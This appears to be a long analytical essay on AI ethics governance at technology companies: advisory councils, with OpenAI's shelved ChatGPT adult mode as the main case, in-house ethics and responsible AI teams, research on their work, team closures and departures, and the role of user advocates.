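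Altman defended the feature to critics such as the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reported that he compared the feature to R-rated films, which adults may watch and children may not. The company would still refuse content that harmed others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently. People who think adults should choose their own reading will find this argument persuasive as far as it goes, but it depends on the company being able to tell adults from children, and on erotica from a chatbot affecting people in much the same way as a film does. According to the Journal, Altman also suggested that erotica would help growth and revenue.

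OpenAI briefed the council on the feature in January 2026. Members unanimously objected, arguing that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in unhealthy ways and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". But the company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

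The Decoder describes the objection as a vote. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* mentions only unanimous warnings, so there may never have been a formal vote. Both articles retell the same Journal report, so neither independently confirms it.

OpenAI's own figures supported the worry about minors. The company planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of checking documents, and at one point its system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. Most might never ask for erotica, but even a small share would be a lot of teenagers. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

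Another report put the error at about 10%, but this was the share of all users misclassified. That measure is less useful here because a company could classify nearly every adult correctly, report a low overall error, and still let many minors through. The company could also set the system to treat doubtful cases as minors, which would keep more teenagers out but lock out more adults, whom Altman wanted to stop treating like children.

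OpenAI employees had raised concerns too, warning of compulsive use, users moving toward increasingly extreme material, and chatbots replacing real relationships. The company limited the planned launch to text, with no erotic images, voice or video, but the reports don't connect that limit to the council.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, ran the team that writes the rules for how people may use the company's products. She had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. She also thought that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak, and that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, around the time of the briefing and after a leave of absence, according to Journal reporting that Landymore retells in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec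 Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*.

OpenAI's stated reason was that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation Beiermeister called "absolutely false". The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised at work. Landymore clearly suspects retaliation, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports the dispute more neutrally. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the allegation was a pretext for removing a critic or she was dismissed for a reason unrelated to her criticism.

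Whatever the truth about the dismissal, other employees who saw an opponent of the feature leave could easily have concluded that opposing it was risky, and such fear is associated with silence. Council members had less to fear because OpenAI could end their advisory role but not their careers, which is probably the strongest argument for including outsiders.

### From postponement to an indefinite hold

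OpenAI missed its December launch date and then its plan for the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the launch again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", and said internal concerns and technical difficulties had also contributed. In mid-March it still hoped to launch in about a month. It told the Journal it believed in treating adults like adults but that "getting the experience right will take more time", Futurism reported.

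On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company confirmed this to the newspaper, according to Android Authority, and said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) said requests for erotica were subject to the existing restrictions.

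Meanwhile OpenAI continued to separate teenagers from adults, and in August it began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, a version with no romantic language and no suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. It goes to every user under 18 whom the company can detect, as Constantin (2026) explains in *ChatGPT for Teens*, so it depends on the same ability to recognise minors that the council had worried about. In October the children's media organisation Common Sense Media found that guardrails promised for this version did not work as described, according to Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. This makes it harder to believe that OpenAI had solved the problem by the spring, though it doesn't prove the council right about adult mode, which nobody outside the company could test.

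### What the council's advice caused

OpenAI heard the experts' objection in January but kept working on the feature, and about two months later it was still planning to launch. The feature was gone by the end of March, but the timing suggests that the experts' advice was not enough by itself to stop it.

OpenAI had several other problems by then. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes the technical ones. Engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content and now struggled to make them produce it reliably. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes involving bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out. These difficulties gave OpenAI a reason to delay regardless of what its advisers thought.

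Some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web suggests this may have been the decisive objection, and Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investors' criticism and internal resistance were decisive. Both accounts are based on Financial Times reporting from anonymous sources. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just told investors that these were among the top risks to its business. In the same week, it closed its video generator, Sora, as part of a return to its core business. OpenAI might have dropped adult mode even without a council.

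Still, the council may have contributed in at least two ways. First, OpenAI said it would study emotional attachment before deciding, and attachment was one of the council's two main objections. The company's employees had raised similar worries, however, so the idea could have come from them. Second, press coverage of the council's warning may have put pressure on OpenAI. The Journal published the warning, including the phrase "sexy suicide coach", in mid-March, and OpenAI shelved the feature less than two weeks later. An investor already worried about OpenAI's reputation would have disliked reading that the company's own experts unanimously opposed the product. If this is what happened, the advice had more effect after it leaked than when the council delivered it. But the timing is also consistent with the engineers having given up.

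The council noticed a serious problem and raised it clearly, but this did not change OpenAI's plan at the time. How much the council contributed to the later decision is unknown. Finding out would require seeing the plans from before and after the January briefing, and anything the executives wrote to each other in March.

### Timing, membership and resignation

Members of Axon's ethics board learned of the drones too late to advise on them, and OpenAI's council gave its known advice on erotica three months after Altman had publicly promised the feature. Once a chief executive has announced a feature, an adviser who opposes it is asking the company to break a promise as well as change a plan. A rule that executives must put sensitive features to the council before announcing them would take one meeting. It wouldn't force anyone to listen, but advisers could at least object while the idea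 was still easy to drop.

OpenAI has since consulted outsiders at what looks like a better time. *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published by the company in September 2026, describes a new independent group that helps guide how OpenAI reviews and communicates mathematical results from its models. OpenAI was still working out how to make those abilities more widely available, so the group still had decisions to influence. Advice on mathematics is also much less likely to conflict with the company's revenue.

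The choice of members destroyed Google's council, but it mattered less at OpenAI than critics expected. OpenAI's council had no specialist in suicide prevention, but one member raised the issue of suicide anyway. OpenAI also picked every member itself, which is normally a good reason to doubt a council's independence, yet all of them opposed a feature that the chief executive had personally announced. Careful selection can bring in people who understand the problems, and it seems that even experts chosen by the company will point them out. It is unclear whether the company will choose similar people next time.

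When advice fails, an outside member can still resign. At Axon, nine members resigned together and in public, and the company paused the project, though many other people had also criticized the drones. Once they resigned, the members lost access to Axon's plans, and the company was free to design a new council as it liked. A threat to resign is therefore probably more effective than a resignation, provided that the company believes the threat and cares about the publicity. At OpenAI, two names disappeared from the list without any public explanation, and an unexplained departure puts little pressure on anyone.

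Lawsuits may give advisers another kind of leverage. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that whistleblowers and "other internal watchdogs" are part of the argument that the company should have known of the dangers. No court has ruled on these allegations. But an executive who expects a complaint to quote a council's warning has a reason to take the warning seriously, even if no rule requires it. That executive also has a reason to avoid written advice, or not to seek advice at all.

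## Ethicists and responsible AI teams employed by the company

Unlike an outside adviser, an in-house ethicist can see the launch calendar, attend the product team's meetings and test a model months before customers see it, but also has more to lose by objecting.

Few of these employees have the word "ethicist" in their title. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 people who were doing this work, or had recently done it, at eight technology companies. Most participants were engineers or product managers, and their work had names such as "responsible AI" or "trust and safety". Five did it as contractors or volunteers.

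### A working week

Ethics staff spend much of their week finding out what the rest of the company is building. Product teams are often not required to share their plans, so ethics staff cultivate contacts on those teams. One researcher, among the first hires on a new team, relied on "folk knowledge" to decide which systems to audit. Product teams sometimes keep release dates secret. One scientist could not get a test version that matched what customers would use, and had to write scripts to copy data from the company's own product.

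A fairness test checks whether a system works worse for some groups of people than for others, so the tester needs to know who belongs to which group. Companies often lack that information, so some teams used language, region or zip code as a rough substitute. One team at a social media company instead measured how much individual users' experiences differed across the whole platform, expecting that a smaller spread would also mean smaller gaps between groups. This is a sensible workaround, but it can miss small groups. If a badly served group makes up 1% of users, helping them will hardly change the overall spread.

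The staff document the company's models, the data that went into each, where the company uses them and who is responsible for them. Sometimes nobody understood a model from end to end because the people who built it had left. The staff also write guidance, such as lists of possible harms, and run workshops on fairness measures or well-known failures elsewhere. When something works for one product, they try to turn it into a tool for all of them. Some built filters for harmful content that any team could use. Others added a fairness measure to the company's A/B testing system so that engineers would see it beside the business figures.

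Ethicists and responsible AI teams have little authority, so they spend a lot of time persuading others and choose projects that help them do it. Working on a popular product lets them show that their work reached many people. A small, easy fix lets them try out a method without much resistance. During a crisis, such as bad press or a tense election, managers give them far more freedom, and a temporary fix can become a permanent project.

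At companies with more developed procedures, the staff also take part in launch reviews, where they read the product team's risk assessments and test results and say what the team has to fix. When they can't agree with the product team, they can escalate to a sympathetic executive or, more effectively, to a lawyer. One participant said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement will overrule executives, however strongly they object.

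Measuring a problem is much easier than getting it fixed, because measuring it doesn't delay a launch. One scientist who joined a high-priority project three months before release was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," although the company had clear AI ethics guidelines and a defined release procedure. On a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team considered them a selling point and kept them, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. These two stories and the one about the scripts come from the same scientist, so they may not be typical.

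Many participants did not want to make the final decision anyway. They saw their job as providing good information, and thought product managers were better placed to weigh harms against cost and usefulness. For the warmer chatbot, such an employee might have the A/B test measure users' emotional attachment as well as daily use. The product manager would then see both numbers and could still choose which to follow.

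### Ethics owners and ethics entrepreneurs

Metcalf, Moss and boyd call these employees "ethics owners" in *Owning Ethics* (2019). In company jargon, the person who "owns" a project oversees it across departments, usually sharing responsibility for it with others. The paper draws on fieldwork in the technology industry and interviews with 17 people, all from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California.

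One of the 17, an ethics owner, worked for a business software company. On a given day she might give a conference talk, have other ethics owners write ideas on sticky notes, work on an academic paper or check one of her company's products. She had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out problematic customers. Metcalf and colleagues find it remarkable that a profit-seeking company pays someone to spend a fair amount of her time criticising the industry.

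"Owning Ethics" argues that ethics owners, the employees responsible for ethics in a company, bring in outside criticism but have to handle it in the company's own way. People in the industry tend to believe that talented engineers can judge hard questions, that technology can solve social problems and that the market rewards the best solutions. An ethical question therefore tends to become a checklist or a software tool, and once someone has completed the checklist, colleagues may feel that ethics "has been done". This way of working could accommodate a month-long test of a warmer chatbot, but not the question of whether a company should sell companionship at all.

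Metcalf and colleagues also worry that risk procedures can make people used to risk. They compare this to NASA before the Challenger disaster, when engineers and managers followed their procedures and gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. They point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so ethics owners learn mostly from other companies' scandals and seldom from their successes.

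Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, prefer to call ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs", after a theory of how individuals establish new practices inside organisations. They argue that companies publish principles and hire ethics staff without changing how they develop products, which sociologists call decoupling. The staff then have to win over one product team after another, like salespeople. Ali interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI. She contacted more than 150, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

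Ali and colleagues found that coworkers were mostly friendly to "ethics entrepreneurs", the employees who promote ethics inside a company, but that three features of the workplace made their work difficult. Companies organise work around launches, so anything that delays one is unwelcome. They reward what they can measure, and a harm that didn't happen is hard to measure. They also reorganise often, which breaks up relationships that ethics entrepreneurs have spent months building. Because the organisation gives them little support, these employees take a personal risk when they object, and the researchers found this especially damaging for people from marginalised backgrounds.

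The two accounts overlap but suggest different remedies. If the main problem is a lack of authority, a company can fix it by making ethics reviews compulsory. Ali recommends this in Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), because a product team can ignore an ethics worker who approaches it as an equal. Some of her interviewees also wanted bonuses for teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. But if Metcalf and colleagues are right about the industry's habits of thought, even a team with full authority might ask only questions that can be answered on a form.

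*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), a study of AI for fighting human trafficking, gives this second view some support. It draws on interviews with 14 people who design or oversee these systems, including police officers, researchers, charity staff and people from commercial firms. They all worked toward a purpose that most people would call ethical, yet they still narrowed some ethical concerns and put off others, partly because they saw different things as problems. An investigator wants evidence for a prosecution, while someone who supports survivors thinks first about their safety. A system that looks for signs of trafficking in escort advertisements can also pick out consensual sex workers, and people may see this as an error rate or a serious harm depending on their profession. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field can't show how common this is, but commercial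 pressure probably doesn't fully explain what happens in technology companies either.

### What 161 studies found

Deng and colleagues cover a much larger body of evidence, with studies from 2019 to August 2025, and report progress. In the earlier studies, fairness testing usually happened because one motivated person pushed for it or a scandal had broken, and some developers found biases by accident. Studies since 2023 describe specialised roles, including responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts, as well as regular testing procedures. Some companies have made good documentation part of employees' performance targets.

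Some of this change may come from researchers talking to different people in different years. One of the reviewed studies avoids that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too felt that AI ethics had become more important.

Yet the most common complaint is still that companies give responsible AI work low priority. The work can become more professional and still fall further behind, as when a company goes from no specialists to five while hiring hundreds of engineers.

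Studies describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed, with a particular shortage of people in design, policy and user-facing roles. Companies assign engineers to their main models first, and even managers who work on responsible AI often give new positions to product development. Responsible AI jobs also tend to be insecure.

Ethics staff are also short of time because they usually have to work to the product team's schedule. When they have a few days for a test that needs weeks, they test only superficially. Many also do work outside their formal roles, which studies have repeatedly linked to burnout. Others see this and choose a different career path in the company, which probably makes staffing harder. Some of those who stay fear that their work is turning into form-filling, or what critics call ethics washing.

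Responsible AI work is harder at startups than at large companies. Startup employees told researchers that they understood why bias testing mattered, but a company that may run out of money in six months will rarely postpone a launch to do it.

In more than 120 of the papers, even people assigned to this work often lacked the training for it. Some removed the sex column from a dataset and assumed this removed the bias. A model can often infer a person's sex from other details, and without the column it is harder to check whether the model is doing this.

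Regulation helps the staff get resources, as Ahlawat and colleagues' participants also found. Employees tell their leaders that a test is necessary for selling in a regulated market, an argument that works best where the legal department is already strong. It can work before a law takes effect, since companies often hire and write policies in advance. But legal priorities can crowd out all other work. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team moved to legal compliance. Another said there was "virtually no way" to get the work done when there was no legal risk and fairness conflicted strongly with the product's results. Work on users' emotional dependence on a chatbot would face the same difficulty wherever no law or lawsuit made that dependence expensive for the company.

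The literature has large gaps. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, with 27 participants on average. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good evidence that a difficulty exists, but they don't reliably show how often it changes a product launch.

Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Most of the research concerns older kinds of AI that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues call for studies of the companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Conditions there could be better, because the companies talk so much about safety, or worse, because they compete so hard. (Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. That gives them a close view of the subject, and an employer with an interest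 in it.)

### Colleagues who think the work does not concern them

Most employees who build AI have no special interest in its ethics. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation. Its governance team had written templates and training material and coached people through them, but the data scientists mostly ignored all this. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a form, and one team filled in its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked another data scientist whether a project raised any concerns, they immediately said there were none.

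Nahar and colleagues suspected that news stories about racist or sexist algorithms had made people think responsible AI was only about race and gender. So they used a language model to write short, vivid stories about harms that a participant's own project might cause. In one example, software that schedules elevator repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee gets stuck in it for hours.

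The researchers tested the stories with 29 practitioners, who each looked for possible harms in one of their own projects. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second task, the researchers randomly assigned each person either two vivid stories or two plain ones of similar length.

| | First task, no stories | Second task, with stories | Change in time | New kinds of harm found in second task |
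|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | +11% | 0.3 per person |
| Vivid stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | +207% | 1.4 per person |

The 207% figure somewhat overstates the effect, because the vivid-story group happened to be quicker on the first task. Still, that group spent twice as long on the second task as the other group, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for first-task speed. People who already cared about the subject gained little.

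It is less clear that the stories improved anyone's product. Participants can easily list a harm they have just read about, and a dramatic story may draw their attention to an unlikely one. A researcher also sat with them while they thought aloud, which is not how most people fill in a form at work. Two months later, nine people answered a follow-up survey. The six who had seen vivid stories reported changes such as stricter data checks, but people who had done nothing may not have replied. An ethics team with few staff could easily try using stories, and a company could test them properly by comparing the fixes that different teams make before launch.

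### The departures at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, a research group that studied the social effects of AI. Gebru had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases in their training data. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had objected to the paper, and said that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. She also criticised the company's record on diversity in an email to an internal group. On 2 December, Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

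Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to leave if the company didn't meet her conditions. He also wrote that her team had submitted the paper for internal approval one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that Google did not usually enforce the two-week rule. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for the doubts the episode had raised, but didn't say that Google had fired her.

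Mitchell then searched her work account for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her out in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. The company said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a security rule while collecting evidence of unfair treatment.

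"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 despite Google's objections, with Margaret Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Far more people probably heard of the criticism because of the dispute. But Google lost both leaders of the team it employed to make such criticisms within three months of each other. Employees can publish only as long as their employer allows it, whereas an outside researcher could have published the same paper without asking Google.

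### Teams that companies closed or moved

Between 2022 and 2026, four companies closed or reorganised at least seven teams that worked on the ethics, safety or social effects of AI and other products.

| Company and team | Size | Date | Stated reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | September 2022 | A preference for teams that each deal with one issue | Other teams; Meta expected most members to do similar work |
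| Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | A small team, of whom one person stayed | November 2022 | Company-wide layoffs, which Elon Musk justified by losses of over $4 million a day | No known successor team |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, 7 by late 2022 | March 2023 | Part of 10,000 layoffs | Product teams and the central Office of Responsible AI |
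| Meta, Responsible AI | Not public | November 2023 | To bring staff closer to product development | Mostly the generative AI group |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Not public | May 2024 | To integrate the work across research | Other research teams |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Not public | October 2024 | Its leader left | Other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Six or seven | February 2026 | Routine reorganisation | Other teams; its leader became "chief futurist" |

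These teams did different jobs. Superalignment was a research group that worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. When its co-leader Jan Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers with particular products. Closures also get into the news more easily than gradual hiring. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years, both in its product teams and in its central office. Deng and colleagues describe a growth in specialised jobs, which makes a similar increase plausible across the industry.

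In six of the seven cases, at least some of the work moved elsewhere, according to the company or the team's former leader. Outsiders can seldom check what happened to it afterwards. The newsletter Platformer came closest with Microsoft, obtaining a recording of an October 2022 meeting at which a vice president told the Ethics and Society team that most of its members would move to product groups. He said that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. The seven people who remained found it difficult to carry out their plans, and lost their jobs about five months later. Former members said that the central office wrote Microsoft's principles, while their team showed designers how to apply them to a product when the designers couldn't see how. That work is easily lost in a reorganisation because the company still has both its principles and its product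 teams.

The recession in the technology industry probably explains part of the pattern in 2022 and 2023. Ahlawat and colleagues conducted their interviews during this period, and several participants lost their jobs before or after being interviewed. At one company, a senior ethics employee had left and a volunteer was informally continuing some of the work. In a downturn, managers first cut what looks optional, including teams that can't quantify the harm they have prevented.

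### OpenAI's head of ethics

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI in August 2025, after nearly four years as Meta's chief ethicist, and left in July 2026. She trained as a political theorist and had worked on ethical approaches to model development, relations between people and AI, and whether machines could be conscious. A person familiar with her role told the Financial Times that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company did not plan to replace her directly (Ramesh, 2026, *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*).

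OpenAI thanked her and replied that AI ethics does not belong to a single person or team, and that several research teams that build its models deal with ethical questions. Neither side has publicly explained why she left. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) places her departure among several prominent exits within a few weeks. Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team, had also left, as had Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist whose Mission Alignment team OpenAI had closed in February.

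The company's reply is reasonable, though limited. One ethicist could not have examined everything OpenAI releases, and much of Bakalar's work concerned broad questions that no launch review would settle. OpenAI also employs many people who work on safety and on the rules for using its products, even if none of them is called an ethicist. Her departure alone is therefore weak evidence of how carefully the company now works.

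It does remove a person colleagues could go to with ethical worries that didn't fit anyone else's job. If everyone is responsible for ethics, OpenAI's researchers have to notice such problems themselves while doing the work they were hired for. The data scientists Nahar and colleagues observed had the same responsibility and a governance team to help them, but mostly didn't take it up. OpenAI's researchers may well be more interested in ethics. Even so, outsiders would no longer know whom to ask whether ethical concerns had changed a model.

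### Embedded staff or a separate team

Companies that close a central team often say that they are embedding its work, which means placing the specialists, or their duties, inside the teams that build products. Sometimes this is a euphemism for cutting the work. It can also be an improvement, because the biggest weakness of central teams is that they find out too late. Some of the people Ali interviewed had been invited to comment only shortly before a launch, when there was time to make only a few of the necessary fixes. A specialist who sits with the product team hears about a proposal, such as a warmer chatbot, while it is still an idea. They also know how the product works, and colleagues are less likely to see them as an inspector. A participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study described product teams that resented outsiders telling them what was right on their own platform.

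A specialist embedded in a product team reports to the product manager, who can assign them other work when a deadline approaches. The specialist may also be the only person on the team who understands a given problem. If ten product teams each have one specialist, all ten could find the same flaw in the company's main model without anyone combining their reports.

A separate team can compare products, build shared tests and train its own people. Its head can take a dispute to the chief executive, and its members get their performance reviews from someone who understands their work. But executives can close the team quickly. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that such a team's work could disappear overnight on the whims of powerful people. Embedded jobs are not obviously safer, because they can disappear one at a time, without press coverage, as people leave and managers hire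 engineers instead.

Deng and colleagues recommend making the work part of ordinary product reviews and launch decisions while keeping dedicated staff, clear responsibilities and a way to escalate concerns. That seems right, although no experiment has compared it with the alternatives. For the warmer chatbot, a specialist in the product team could spot the risk of dependence at the start. A central team would design the month-long test, set the specialist's pay and take a bad result to senior management if the product team wanted to launch anyway.

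This arrangement is expensive and a little awkward, since the specialist effectively has two bosses. A startup with fifteen employees can't afford it, and would probably do better to give one trusted person this responsibility and regular time with the chief executive. A large company could test whether it works by assigning embedded specialists, supported by a central team, to a random half of its product teams, then counting the serious problems each half fixes before launch and those users report afterwards. OpenAI could make its own claim easier to check by naming, for each major release, the person responsible for ethical questions and one change that resulted from their work.

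## User advocates

A user advocate's job is to argue for users' interests, including when these conflict with growth or revenue. Ethicists may consider anyone the company affects, and many try to weigh all the interests fairly. An advocate takes users' side, much as a defence lawyer takes a client's, and lets whoever makes the decision weigh the competing interests.

### Four jobs that look similar

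A company that employs user researchers or support staff may believe it already has a user advocate. Suppose a woman writes to the company that she talks to the warmer chatbot until three every morning and can't stop.

| Role | Main task | Likely response to her message |
|---|---|---|
| User researcher | Finds out what people do and want | Interview her and similar users, and report how common the problem seems |
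| Customer support | Solves individual customers' problems | Show her how to change the chatbot's personality or cancel her subscription |
| Ombudsman | Handles complaints neutrally | Hear both sides and judge whether the company treated her fairly |
| Consumer representative on a committee | Gives consumers' views at meetings | Mention her case if the committee discusses the chatbot |
| User advocate | Argues for users' interests | Press the product team to make stopping easier, and escalate if it refuses |

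User research is the role closest to user advocacy, but a company can use its findings either to protect users or to increase usage. If research finds that lonely people respond strongly to warmth, the company has a reason for caution, but it could also use that finding to raise daily use. One person could do both research and advocacy. Combining advocate and ombudsman would work badly, because an ombudsman is meant to be neutral and the company would have little reason to trust one who also argues for users.

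### Who does this work at AI companies

AI companies seldom, if ever, employ anyone with the title "user advocate". Web searches for such posts in 2025 and 2026 found none at OpenAI, Anthropic or Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. The searches could have missed posts that a company advertised only on its own site or filled without advertising. One firm's staff handbook has a page called *User Advocate*, but the job is to manage relationships with a portfolio of clients. These advocates are expected to protect a client "aggressively" if necessary, which presumably helps the firm keep the client.

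Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, once had a User Advocacy team. Mozilla's *Advocacy*, an undated page from the years when the company also made a phone operating system, lists six members. They combined feedback from several channels with quantitative research, and their mission was to make sure that people "at all levels of the organization" heard from users. The page mentions no power to delay a release. In a later interview published by Mozilla, its head of customer experience, Justin Rochell, said that his team had moved from being told about plans to influencing them. This happened after a new chief product officer invited him to a monthly leadership meeting, an invitation that the next product chief could withdraw.

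At the large AI companies, several kinds of staff do parts of the job:

- Policy staff set limits on how the product should behave. In Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, User Well-being*, a job advertisement, the company sought an expert on mental health, flattery, delusions and emotional attachment to write policies, design tests and advise on safeguards.
- Enforcement staff apply those limits. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, User Well-Being* covers child safety, mental health, abuse and age checks.
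- Product teams build protective features. According to OpenAI's *Product Manager, Youth*, its Youth Well-Being team works on age prediction, parental controls and access to crisis support.
- Partnership staff bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships* describes a post whose holder sets up expert councils and tracks how their advice informs decisions.

These people may well do more for users than a lone advocate could, but their goals are mixed. According to the job advertisement, OpenAI's youth product manager is supposed to keep teenagers safe and also to turn their needs into "high-impact product opportunities". If a feature makes teenagers use ChatGPT more and sleep less, the same person has to argue both for and against it. Neither this advertisement nor Anthropic's for a policy manager mentions a right to object to a launch, although an advertisement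 might leave that out.

Support staff have mixed goals too. OpenAI's *Product Engagement Manager, User Operations* includes helping customers get the most "value and adoption" from the company's products in the support team's work. Other employees represent the company to the public. Marketing Brew reports that Anthropic and Cohere, another AI developer, advertised jobs shaping the public story about responsible or safe AI.

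### How users' views reach product teams

Deng and colleagues found that before 2022, practitioners knew they should involve users, but there was little evidence that they did. Since 2023, more studies have described users testing products or deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Some teams also use incidents reported to customer service in formal audits. Contact with users still usually comes late and is mostly indirect, through user researchers who pass on what they learned.

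Teams also rely on ordinary user research and customer support, which were not designed for this purpose and rarely cover safety or fairness. A support form may have categories for billing and lost passwords but none for reporting that a family member has come to believe the chatbot is a prophet. Companies also struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups for research, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. Executives can be reluctant to show outsiders an unfinished feature, even though objections would be easiest to act on at that stage.

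Complaints give a similarly incomplete picture. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, warns firms about this in its *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty*. It cites a 2022 survey in which 18.6% of bank customers who had a problem did not report it. Those customers knew that something was wrong, but chatbot users may not. Many people liked the flattering version of GPT‑4o, and someone whom a chatbot has encouraged in a bad plan may never connect the harm to the chatbot.

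Some users find it much easier to be heard than others. Deng and colleagues describe teams whose work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly demanded it. OpenAI has advertised for a *Technical Community Lead, Pro* to help expert users document problems and turn their experience into product feedback. This is sensible because experts notice faults that others miss, but their requests are not a reliable guide to what typical users want.

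Staff who have little contact with users have to rely on their own sense of what matters. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared AI practitioners' priorities with the public's. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the study analysed answers from 516 of the 743 people recruited to match the US census, 607 of 755 crowdworkers (who do small online tasks such as labelling data) and 140 of 175 AI practitioners.

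Each participant chose the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. In the census sample, 76% chose safety, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also tended to rate the values as less important when they considered particular systems, such as one that predicts whether bank customers will repay loans.

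A more representative workforce would probably close only part of this gap. The practitioners included fewer women and far fewer Black respondents than the census sample, and these differences explained about 15% of their lower ratings. They were also twice as likely to call themselves liberal-leaning (52% versus 26%), and this explained about 27% of the difference over fairness.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 had answered an open call on Twitter, so the sample may not represent the profession. The survey also came before ChatGPT and covered loans, medical diagnosis, advertising and film recommendations. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study that builds on it, points out that such a survey reveals little about why people rank values as they do.

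Respondents within the same group also disagreed a great deal about how important each value was. The type of system, the respondent's group and their personal background together explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings. An advocate who makes a general claim about users, such as that they care about privacy, is therefore speaking for a majority at best.

Jakesch and colleagues suggest a modest use for such data, in which a team would have to justify going against a widely held preference. An advocate could insist on having that justification in writing. The researchers don't think opinion data can replace ethical reasoning, and they are surely right, because a majority can prefer something that treats a minority badly.

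### Which users, and which of their wishes

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no typical user for an advocate to represent. Heavy users generate the most data, paying customers are the most expensive to lose, and people who have given up on the product generate no data. An advocate who speaks for the majority adds little, since decisions based on usage data already favour what most people like. It makes more sense to speak for people who are missing from or underrepresented in that data.

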